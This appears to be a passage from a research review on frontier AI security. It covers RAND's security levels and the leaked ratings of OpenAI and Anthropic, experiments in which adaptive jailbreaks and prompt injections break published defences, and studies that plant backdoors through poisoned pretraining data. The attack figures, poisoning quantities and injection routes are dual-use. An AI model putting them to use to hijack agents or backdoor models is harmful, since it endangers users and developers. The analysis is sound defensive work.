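RAND collected the scores in rounds. It asked the experts for estimates, showed them tentative scores, invited corrections, and then brought them together in workshops. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the published score is a conceptual "center of mass" that nobody could recalculate. When evidence contradicted an expert, RAND followed the evidence. For example, it ignored a claim that a class of attackers couldn't carry out an attack that members of that class had already carried out.

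Discussion of this kind can correct mistakes. RAND says that even some senior security experts haven't heard of certain offensive tools, or presume they can't work. Someone who has investigated an attack that used such tools can correct these experts in a few minutes.

The procedure also has weaknesses. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on the scores they disputed. A score that drew no objection may have had wide support, or few people may have felt able to judge it. People who see a tentative number tend to stay close to it, and a confident speaker can sway a workshop. Rounding also hides disagreement, which matters a lot for side channels, since a 3 could result from everybody choosing 3 or from half choosing 1 and half choosing 5.

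The deeper problem is that experts who estimate what a top-priority state operation could do may never find out whether they were right, because both successful and failed thefts can stay secret. Weather forecasters find out the next day, and good ones learn from it. Without results to compare, nobody can say whether the security experts tend to overestimate or underestimate the threat.

Expert elicitation can show that an attack is possible when an expert can point to a case. It can also roughly rank attackers, and it gives companies and governments a common vocabulary, which was one of RAND's main aims. It can't establish how likely it is that somebody will steal a given model, or show that a given set of defences would stop a given attacker. The scale is most reliable for amateurs and criminals and much less reliable for the step from SL3 to SL4, which is the step at issue in the dispute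 about today's developers.

The scores are also more than two years old, and RAND warned that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially. RAND defined its attacker classes by people, time and money, but one specialist with several weeks and a capable AI model can do more in 2026 than in 2024. The scores for the lower classes are therefore probably too low now.

### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

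RAND has since applied the same approach to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems or make them cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 attack vectors, again in nine categories. It proposes five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five attacker classes, and renames the older levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5.

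About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. A rival who obtained several years of unpublished techniques could therefore save a great deal of money and time.

Weights are a single large file that a company can keep on a few guarded servers. An insight might exist in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of dozens of researchers, and a few lines of code or a short conversation may be enough to pass it on. Limiting how much data can leave the building is a strong defence for a file of several terabytes, but it doesn't stop someone from mentioning an insight at a conference.

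The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human intelligence and other non-cyber threats as highly feasible for every class from OC1 to OC5. This partly undermines grading attackers by their budget. If an amateur can learn a secret from a careless employee, the difference between a budget of $1,000 and one of $1 billion matters less than the number of people who know the secret. Some secrets also leak without an attacker, when an employee talks too much.

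The report's remedy is compartmentalisation, which means that few people know a complete technique and few machines hold it. ISL1 and ISL2 mostly extend ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal classification of information, an insider-threat programme and separated networks. At ISL4 and ISL5, a company might need isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication. It may be unable to arrange some of these without government help.

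Researchers make progress partly by talking to each other, so these measures would slow the work they protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't say which insights justify slowing research. They allow that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights. That seems defensible, because a stolen technique is less immediately useful than stolen weights. The thief still needs the computers, data and staff to train a model with it. But somebody who has the weights can work out some of the techniques behind them.

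### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND SL3. The article, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), attributes the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said that the companies could do much more and that somebody should require them to.

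Other outlets repeated the story with small differences. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) also places the companies "at or just below" SL3, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) places both below it. The distinction matters little for a capable state, which could probably get past either level of security, but it matters for criminals and insiders, because a company below SL3 can't count on stopping them.

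Anthropic disputed how the newspaper characterised the assessments and said that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. Reuters couldn't verify the story independently. If Anthropic's description is right, outsiders estimated which defences the companies have, then rated them on a scale that itself depends on expert estimates of which defences would be enough. Outside reviewers may miss secret defences, but they may also miss mistakes that only an insider would see, so lack of access makes the rating less certain without showing that it is too low.

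RAND's 2024 framework deals only with theft, copying and imitation, although some coverage, such as Faisal's, described its scale as also measuring protection against tampering.

### The attackers that Anthropic places out of scope

Anthropic's own statements are better evidence than the leaked rating, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. An appendix to its August 2026 Risk Report covers the security of its model weights, which it protects under an internal standard called ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) introduced that standard with Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 is different from RAND SL3, despite the shared number.

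ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary, lists criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies as the attackers that ASL-3 is meant to stop. Two kinds of attacker are explicitly out of scope: sophisticated insiders, and states that use new chains of zero-days. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer meets that higher bar, itself included.

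The exclusion of states is only partial. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a critical commentary on the same document, takes it to cover state attackers in general. But AI for Less Suffering, a website that reproduces parts of Anthropic's original ASL-3 announcement, quotes a footnote that excludes state threats "other than those using non-novel attack chains". On that wording, Anthropic intends to stop a state agency that uses known methods but does not promise to stop one that exploits unknown flaws.

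The exclusion of insiders is broader than the term "sophisticated insider" suggests, and it covers the employees best placed to steal the weights. Version 2.2 of the company's safety policy counted an employee as a sophisticated insider if they had persistent access to systems that process the weights, or could request temporary access. This definition depended on access, not skill, so an ordinary engineer with a grievance could qualify.

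RAND puts insiders in OC3, the class that SL3 should withstand. A developer that excludes its most trusted employees from its threat model therefore has a gap at SL3, even leaving state attackers aside. This may be part of why the reviewers hesitated between "at" and "just below" level 3, though their reasoning is unpublished.

The August report names ten controls, including limits on how much data can leave the network, two-person approval for access to the weights, and hardware security keys. The website ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. The redactions are understandable, since a list of weaknesses would help a thief, but they leave outsiders unable to tell which controls work everywhere and which have large exceptions.

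Anthropic expects defending its model weights to get harder for three reasons. It is adding computers at several providers whose security varies. AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences mature. And as the company checks customers more strictly and makes distillation more difficult, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 generally and offered Claude Mythos 5 only to invited organisations. The two models have identical weights, but Fable 5's filters block more. Anybody who copied the weights could run them without either set of filters. thezvi is more worried about an unreleased model, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, that Anthropic keeps for internal use. Withholding a model from customers doesn't protect it from theft, and its scarcity may make it a better target.

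People can also gain unauthorized access to a model without stealing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key for Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology. The incident falls outside RAND's framework because nobody took any weights.

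### What Anthropic plans to do about it

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that the company's 2026 policy recommends RAND SL4 for the whole industry. By Anthropic's own account, no frontier developer has reached that level. The recommendation isn't dishonest, but customers and governments shouldn't mistake it for a description of current practice.

According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company was sceptical in May 2026 that isolated networks, with no connection to the outside, would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It also aims to complete "a strong majority" of a separate list of company-wide security improvements by July 2027. The roadmap says that Anthropic can't guarantee any specific level of effectiveness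 against future attackers.

Most of the work on the prototype went into finding out how much productivity staff would lose. Anthropic says it didn't concentrate on comparable physical security, and in October it added a separate goal for the physical security of its data centres. Physical access was one of the categories on which RAND's experts disagreed most, so it is hard to say how well the isolated networks would protect a model without strong physical security.

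## Experiments on attacks through a model's inputs

Jailbreaks and prompt injections require only text, so researchers can try them thousands of times on a real model and count the successes. Stealing a model's weights requires getting into the computers that hold them, and RAND could only ask experts how often that would work. Published success rates for jailbreaks and prompt injections range from 0.01% to 100%. Some of that range reflects differences between models, but much of it comes from what the testers let the attacker know and how many attempts they allowed.

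### Twelve defences retested

Researchers who propose a defence often test it only on a fixed list of old attacks, or with a general-purpose attack program that nobody has adjusted to the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers with generous computing power. The team included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded in most test cases:

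| Defence | Intended mechanism | Share of test cases in which adaptive attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Markers or repetition keep the model's attention on the user's task | Above 95%, compared with as little as 1% for a fixed list of attacks |
| RPO | An optimised instruction steers the model away from harmful answers | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Training on examples of attacks | 100% |
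| MetaSecAlign | Training on examples of attacks | 96%, compared with 2% for a fixed list |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model screens text for attacks | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate model screens text for attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | A hidden test reveals whether a text has diverted the model | 100% |
| MELON | A hidden second run reveals actions that the user didn't ask for | 95% |

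The team attacked MELON twice, providing a rare measurement of how much secrecy protects a defence. An attack designed without any knowledge of the defence succeeded in 76% of cases, and full knowledge raised that to 95%. Secrecy would have helped, but most attacks would still have succeeded.

The attackers included both programs and people. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks unreliable for language models and recommend automated methods that work directly on the wording, which is another reason the old argument about gradients matters less here. The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online contest. On a selected subset of the tests, they collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Hundreds of people had more chances than one program, but a product that withstands an automated test may still fail against human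 attackers. The comparison dates from 2025, and programs built on newer models may have narrowed the gap.

The figures can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues generally kept each original paper's own benchmark and chose whichever attack seemed most likely to work. The figures also don't measure how much effort a defence takes to beat, because the team wanted to know only whether it could fail. Safes are rated by how many minutes they hold out against a burglar with tools. An AI defence that took every attacker a day of computing to beat would be useful in much the same way, but it would count as broken in this study.

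### Tests on agents

A US government test found a similar gap between old attacks and tailored ones. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses "agent hijacking" to mean an indirect prompt injection that makes an agent do something harmful. CAISI used AgentDojo, a public test bed from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, team messaging and banking. In each scenario, an agent working on a legitimate task comes across planted instructions.

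The agent ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was among the most resistant models at the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for this model, and the best of them succeeded in 81% of scenarios, compared with 11% for the strongest attack already in the test bed. The testers developed the new attacks on one set of office tasks and measured them on another. The attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system that will read the planted text.

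*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public contest that the security company Gray Swan held in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their own rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated settings. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once in every setting.

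Zou and colleagues report that attacks succeeded in 12.7% of user sessions overall. The success rate per attempt was about 3.4%. Participants who planted text in material that the agent would read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for those who addressed the agent directly. An assistant that only talks to its own user is therefore much harder to attack than one that also reads incoming mail.

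After the contest, Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, some of which hadn't taken part. A single attempt broke the agent's rules in 20% to 60% of the settings, depending on the model, and ten attempts raised the rate to nearly 100% for most models. The rates are high because every attack in the collection had already worked on at least one model. They therefore apply to an attacker who starts with a good collection, which is a reasonable assumption about a professional.

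*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Gray Swan contest that defined success more strictly. For an attack to count, the agent usually had to carry out the harmful action and give the user a final reply that concealed it. Across 13 models, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

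A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, yet attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues attribute more of the difference to the developer's training methods than to general ability. A buyer can't assume that the most capable model is the safest to connect to a mailbox.

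Attacks also transferred between models, though mostly in one direction. The 44 selected attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the selected attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an openly published model, worked on Opus. One participant wrote a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. If an operator uses a second vendor's assistant to catch the first one's errors, the same planted text might mislead both.

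### How repetition changes the odds

RAND noted that repeated attempts make a theft more likely to succeed, and a prompt injection is much cheaper to repeat. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. When *k* attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, they all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

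$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The chance reaches 50% after roughly 0.69/*p* attempts, where *p* is the success rate per attempt, or 69 attempts in this example. If the success rate falls to a tenth, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance, which is a real obstacle for a person typing each one but hardly any for a program.

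Real attempts are rarely independent. CAISI tested attacks on five harmful tasks, trying each attack 25 times. The average success rate was 57% for a single attempt and rose to only 80% after 25, whereas the formula for independent attempts predicts near-certain success after ten. The formula overestimated success because the tasks differed so much. Some attacks worked nearly every time, so repeating them added little, while others kept failing.

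When some targets are more vulnerable than others, putting the average success rate into the formula overstates the chance that repeated attempts will succeed. For example, if half of all targets are immune and each attempt on the other half has a 2% chance of success, the average rate is 1%. But 100 attempts on a randomly chosen target succeed only 43% of the time, not the 63% that the formula gives. If one target in a hundred always falls and the rest never do, the average is again 1%, but repeated attempts don't improve the attacker's chances.

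Attackers also learn from their failures, so later attempts can be more likely to succeed than if attempts were independent. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants weren't running out of weaknesses to find. Successes against several models rose faster for a while, possibly because somebody had found an attack that worked widely. These totals combine many people and dozens of scenarios, so they can't show how fast a single attacker improves.

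Many attackers don't need to beat one particular target. An attacker who sends the same email to 10,000 people's assistants, with a 0.2% chance of success against each, will hijack 20 of them on average. Whether the attempts are independent affects only the spread around that average. If all the assistants run on the same model and respond in much the same way, most campaigns may fail completely and a few may succeed on a very large scale.

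The formula also assumes that nobody reacts, but a provider can suspend an account after a few suspicious requests, and a user may notice something odd and stop using the assistant. These reactions reduce *k* but don't change *p*. They work better against jailbreaks, where the attacker needs an account, than against malicious text on a web page that any number of agents may visit.

### Success rates in 2026

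Developers now report much lower success rates for attacks than in early 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, gives a success rate of 0.21% per attempt for indirect prompt injection, down from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 330 for an even chance of success against Astra, compared with about 18 against Sol. For users who try to override the developer's instructions directly, the card gives a rate of 0.01%.

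That is real progress, but the attacker in these tests was GPT-Red, OpenAI's own automated red-teaming system. OpenAI trains its models to resist GPT-Red's attacks. MetaSecAlign also did very well until somebody wrote new attacks for it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that the earlier model's figures come from attempts in OpenAI's test environments and are not the probability of a breach in a real product.

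OpenAI's jailbreak tests are better designed in this respect. Some of the attackers had no part in producing the training data, and in one test they could adjust their approach over several turns of conversation. For a budget of *n* attempts, the model passes only if it resists all *n*. This measures the effect of repetition directly, without assuming that attempts are independent. The tests leave out the filters that OpenAI adds to its products, and those filters should make jailbreaking even harder.

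Attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 vary so much by task that a single rate for the model would be meaningless. According to SuperAlign, a website that reproduces some of Anthropic's results for the model, attackers hijacked an agent that operates a computer through its screen 17.8% of the time with one attempt. With 200 attempts, they succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% when Anthropic's extra safeguards were on. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood every attack, even after 200 attempts.

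Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The headline figure of 0.41% could be a share of scenarios or of attempts. If it is a share of scenarios, it already accounts for the 200 attempts, and Fable 5 is very hard to hijack. If it is a share of attempts, and the attempts were independent, an attacker who made 200 of them would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

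The choice of benchmark can also affect how robust a model appears. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 states that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by researchers in Norway, concludes from the same card that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that a reassuring summary obscured this. Both statements can be true because the card covers several tests. In September, Anthropic called the next version, Mythos 5.1, its most robust model so far on the external benchmark.

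Independent tests would be more conclusive than another system card. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (2026) discusses the results that Dziemian and colleagues published, and argues that such comparisons help users choose a model. It also mentions separate government tests in which models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack than leading American ones. For example, attackers could more easily make them run malware or send out login details.

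### When more training attacks gave a weaker defence

Developers often harden an agent by having an AI system generate attacks, keeping those that work, and training the agent to resist them. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that training on a larger collection of these attacks gave a weaker defence in three of four comparisons.

He et al. ran two published attack generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies on 40 different tasks with three kinds of attack that neither had seen, and recorded the worst result. The copy trained on the larger PISmith collection was compromised on 19 tasks, and the copy trained on the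 RL-Hammer collection on 11.

The other three comparisons used a different model, a different training method, or both. The larger collection did worse in two of them (11 tasks to 10, and 8 to 6) and better in the third (5 to 6). Differences of one or two tasks in 40 could easily be due to chance, so the finding depends almost entirely on the first comparison.

It also doesn't mean that training on attacks does harm. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, explains that the researchers chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already beaten the untrained Qwen3-4B on them. Even the weaker of the two trained copies therefore improved on the untrained model.

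He and his colleagues think part of the reason is repetition. Once a generator finds a trick that works, it earns its reward by using the trick again on other tasks. Both generators have features to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so rephrasing an old attack satisfies them. Thousands of rephrased attacks may teach the agent to resist only one trick.

To check this, He and colleagues sorted the attacks by underlying strategy and measured how well each collection, as it grew, accounted for attacks from an unrelated source. Both collections stopped improving early. This only partly supports the explanation, because RL-Hammer's collection was repetitive too and still produced the better defence. The measure also relies on a language model's judgement of how similar two strategies are.

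The PIPETTE system rewards its attack generator for working attacks that use a new strategy. Ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, on average, against the agents it trained. Attackers who revised their text over about 250 attempts still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks. A vendor's claim to have trained its agent on thousands of successful attacks therefore gives a buyer little information unless the vendor also reports how varied the attacks were and who tested the trained agent.

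### Defences and their cost in usefulness

A model can defeat a jailbreak by refusing, because the user's request is the problem. Refusal is a poor response to prompt injection, because the user is innocent and still needs an answer. The agent has to ignore the planted instruction, keep the useful information around it and complete the user's task.

Training can make this worse. An agent may learn to give up whenever a document looks suspicious, blocking the attack but also abandoning the user's task. In the experiments by He and colleagues, Llama-8B, another small model, could finish 40% of ordinary tasks before standard training on attacks and between 15% and 30% afterward. Qwen3-4B's completion rate fell by between 1 and 12 percentage points. Training doesn't always cause this loss. The Qwen model that PIPETTE trained completed 65% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the original's 62%.

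Filters are easier to add to an existing product. Nasr and colleagues still recommend them as one layer of defense because they stop some unsophisticated attackers. But many successful injections look like routine business messages, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate mail.

Training and filters are meant to lower the probability that an attack succeeds. David C's alternative was to put exact limits on what a manipulated model can do. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in March 2025. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how it divides the work. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model processes the untrusted material but has no access to tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks the source of each piece of data, and checks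 a set of rules before every action. If a planted instruction changes the recipient of a payment, for example, the software can refuse to send the money because the new account number came from an untrusted email.

On AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes its performance on the user's tasks as comparable. Repeating an attack does not help if the rules forbid the action, because they block every attempt. This holds only if the rules are correct and the software that enforces them has no flaws. Someone also has to write rules for every tool that an agent uses.

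An average over a benchmark can hide large drops in performance on particular tasks. CaMeL suits requests that the first model can plan in advance, such as paying the invoice from a named supplier. It is much less suited to the open-ended requests that many people most want to hand over to an agent, such as dealing with whatever has arrived in the inbox, because the plan then depends on material that the first model isn't allowed to read.

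Meta's "Rule of Two", from October 2025, is a rule of thumb for designers and needs no special software. Under the rule, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties in any one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. An email assistant that reads strangers' messages, searches the owner's archive and sends replies has all three, so the owner must either approve its actions or give up one of its functions. Approving every message removes much of the point of having an assistant.

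Neither the Rule of Two nor CaMeL would have prevented the accident in the grid operator's control room, where the assistant only gave advice. The Rule of Two would allow such an assistant because it could not change anything, and CaMeL's rules control actions and data flow but don't check whether a statement is true. Restricted designs protect best against data theft and unauthorised payments.

### How well the tests represent real attackers

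The contests made attacks easier in some ways than they would be in practice. Dziemian and colleagues let participants see the whole conversation before the attack and told them which action to aim for. A real attacker would have to find out or guess, and might never learn why an attempt failed. Participants also risked nothing by failing, since nobody would suspend their accounts or call the police.

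For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn. That description is fair given how much the attackers knew, but doubtful given their range of skill. The rates are averages over every attempt, including those by beginners and exploratory ones by experts. A small number of skilled participants produced a large share of the successes, and a professional with the same information would probably do better than the average. The concealment requirement also excluded attacks that did the damage but left visible traces, even though a thief who needs only a minute may not need to hide them.

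The contests provide better evidence of the resources attackers need. Gray Swan offered $171,800 in prizes in the first contest, or less than $3 for each success, and $40,000 in the second, or less than $5. The true cost was higher because most of the participants' time went unpaid, but one person working for a few weeks at little expense still fits RAND's two lowest classes of attacker, OC1 and OC2. Attackers who could not steal a well-guarded model can therefore hijack an agent, so a company can't dismiss the threat even if no foreign state is interested in the company.

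These experiments show that the weakness exists and that ordinary people can exploit it, which is enough reason to restrict an agent that handles payments. They don't measure how often anyone attacks real products, where the incentives are different. Contestants earn prizes for each success, but a criminal profits from a hijacked agent only if the agent can reach money or data worth selling.

Gray Swan's contests have become more realistic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds of the prompt injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026, with scenarios meant to be as hard as the real tasks that leading models can do. It also describes a three-week public bounty for attacks on the agent software that companies run. The bounty removes much of the doubt that comes from testing in simulated settings, although participants still have permission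 to attack and a reason to report what they find.

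## Experiments on tampering with a model before release

Gray Swan's contestants attacked finished models. Someone who tampers with a model before its release doesn't have to get past its safeguards later, because the released model already contains the weakness. How serious this threat is depends mostly on how much of the training data, or of the supply chain that handles the data and weights, the attacker must control. One person might be able to poison a frontier model if it takes only a few hundred web pages, but only a very large operation could do it if it takes a fixed share of the training data.

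Most of the experiments concern pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In this stage, a model learns from huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller, chosen sets of examples that teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Outsiders can publish web pages that may end up in the pretraining data, but they seldom have access to the fine-tuning data.

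### A fixed number of documents

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues argued that outsiders could alter some of the material in public training datasets. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, summarise the 2023 paper as estimating that an attacker could potentially manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used public dataset. This was evidence that attackers could tamper with training data, but it didn't show how much poisoned text an attack needs. Later experiments on pretraining usually assumed that the attacker controlled a percentage of the data, such as 0.1%.

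Souly's team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (individual weights). Larger models received proportionally more clean text, as is normal, but the number of poisoned documents was always 100, 250 or 500. These documents were meant to teach the models a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase and writing normally otherwise.

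The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

A fixed number is more dangerous than a fixed percentage because training on more text would not make the attack harder. Supplying 0.1% of the largest model's training text would take about 155,000 documents of the same average length, and for a model trained on a hundred times as much text, it would take more than 15 million. If the number is fixed, 250 documents would be enough for either model. The developer of the larger model also collects text from more places where an attacker could leave them.

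Souly and colleagues found much the same in smaller tests with a different behaviour (switching from English to German) and in fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, raising the total number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

There is at least one reported exception. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes a fine-tuning attack whose success depended on the percentage of training examples that were poisoned. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on twice as many of each. That comparison is weak evidence by itself, since the result would look the same if 2,000 poisoned examples were already more than enough.

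### Getting the documents into a training set

In its own account of the 250-document study, Anthropic plays down how much the result helps attackers. It says attackers' main difficulty was always getting material they control into a training set, and that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. But attackers usually can't guarantee that any page will be included, and when most planted pages don't make it into the training set, the number needed there matters a great deal.

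Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many get lost. They considered text that outsiders post in the comment sections of other people's websites. About 3.4% of the web pages they sampled had comments, 71.9% of simulated comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters that remove low-quality pages. The chance of reaching the training set is the product of the three:

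$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting. Placing 155,000 documents would require trying well over 100 million pages.

The estimate may make the attack look easier than it is. The simulated comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the poisoned documents in Souly's study averaged 1,680 tokens. Neither study shows that 250 short comments would have the same effect as 250 long documents. Graf's team also posted nothing on real websites, to avoid harming them, so the estimate doesn't account for sites that would have blocked automated posts. It also relies on the filters of one open dataset, which may be looser or stricter than leading developers' private filters.

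### Larger models and more harmful behaviour

Souly and colleagues don't claim that their result applies to every model or every kind of backdoor. The largest model they trained is very small by 2026 standards, and producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to plant. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code or bypassing safeguards.

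Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters to work as agents that type commands into a computer. They planted a backdoor that made the agent run a command chosen by the attacker, using poisoned text that made up 0.1% of the pretraining data. They tried each test prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the agent produced the command at least once.

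The 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger could occur naturally in the user's own request, but on only 10.5% when the attacker had to insert an unusual string into material the agent would read. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never produced the command, and their scores on ordinary tests of ability matched those of clean models.

That 0.1% was about half a million documents, though. With 2,500 documents, the inserted trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in Souly's models. So a similar amount of text had a much weaker effect when the planted behaviour was harmful and the model had gone through all its later training. The comparison is rough because the triggers and models differed, and Hu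 and colleagues didn't report how the more effective, natural trigger performed with so few documents. Even so, these results don't support using 250 as the number of documents needed to hijack an agent.

Evidence about models above 13 billion parameters comes mainly from fine-tuning. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* covers 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and finds the larger ones significantly more susceptible. This is reason to doubt that size will protect frontier models, but an attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, which developers usually select themselves or buy from contractors. Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker could infiltrate a contractor, but say the feasibility of this is less studied than that of planting text on the web.

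### Whether later training removes a backdoor

A backdoor planted in pretraining matters to users only if it survives the fine-tuning that follows. Souly and colleagues write that they did not assess persistence through realistic safety training, and in their small tests the backdoor mostly disappeared. Additional training brought the success rate of the German backdoor close to zero in a model poisoned during pretraining, and below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they had poisoned during fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues misread this study when they cite it as evidence that backdoors planted in pretraining survive fine-tuning.

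Those small tests favoured the defender. The additional training taught the models to answer German questions in English, so it targeted the behaviour the researchers had planted. A real developer wouldn't know which behaviour to train against.

The two studies from 2026 that included later training had conflicting results on the effect of model size. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. When poisoned text made up 0.1% of the data, the largest model favoured the planted company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After fine-tuning, the difference was 2.6 points. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend. After all later training, their natural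 trigger worked on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest.

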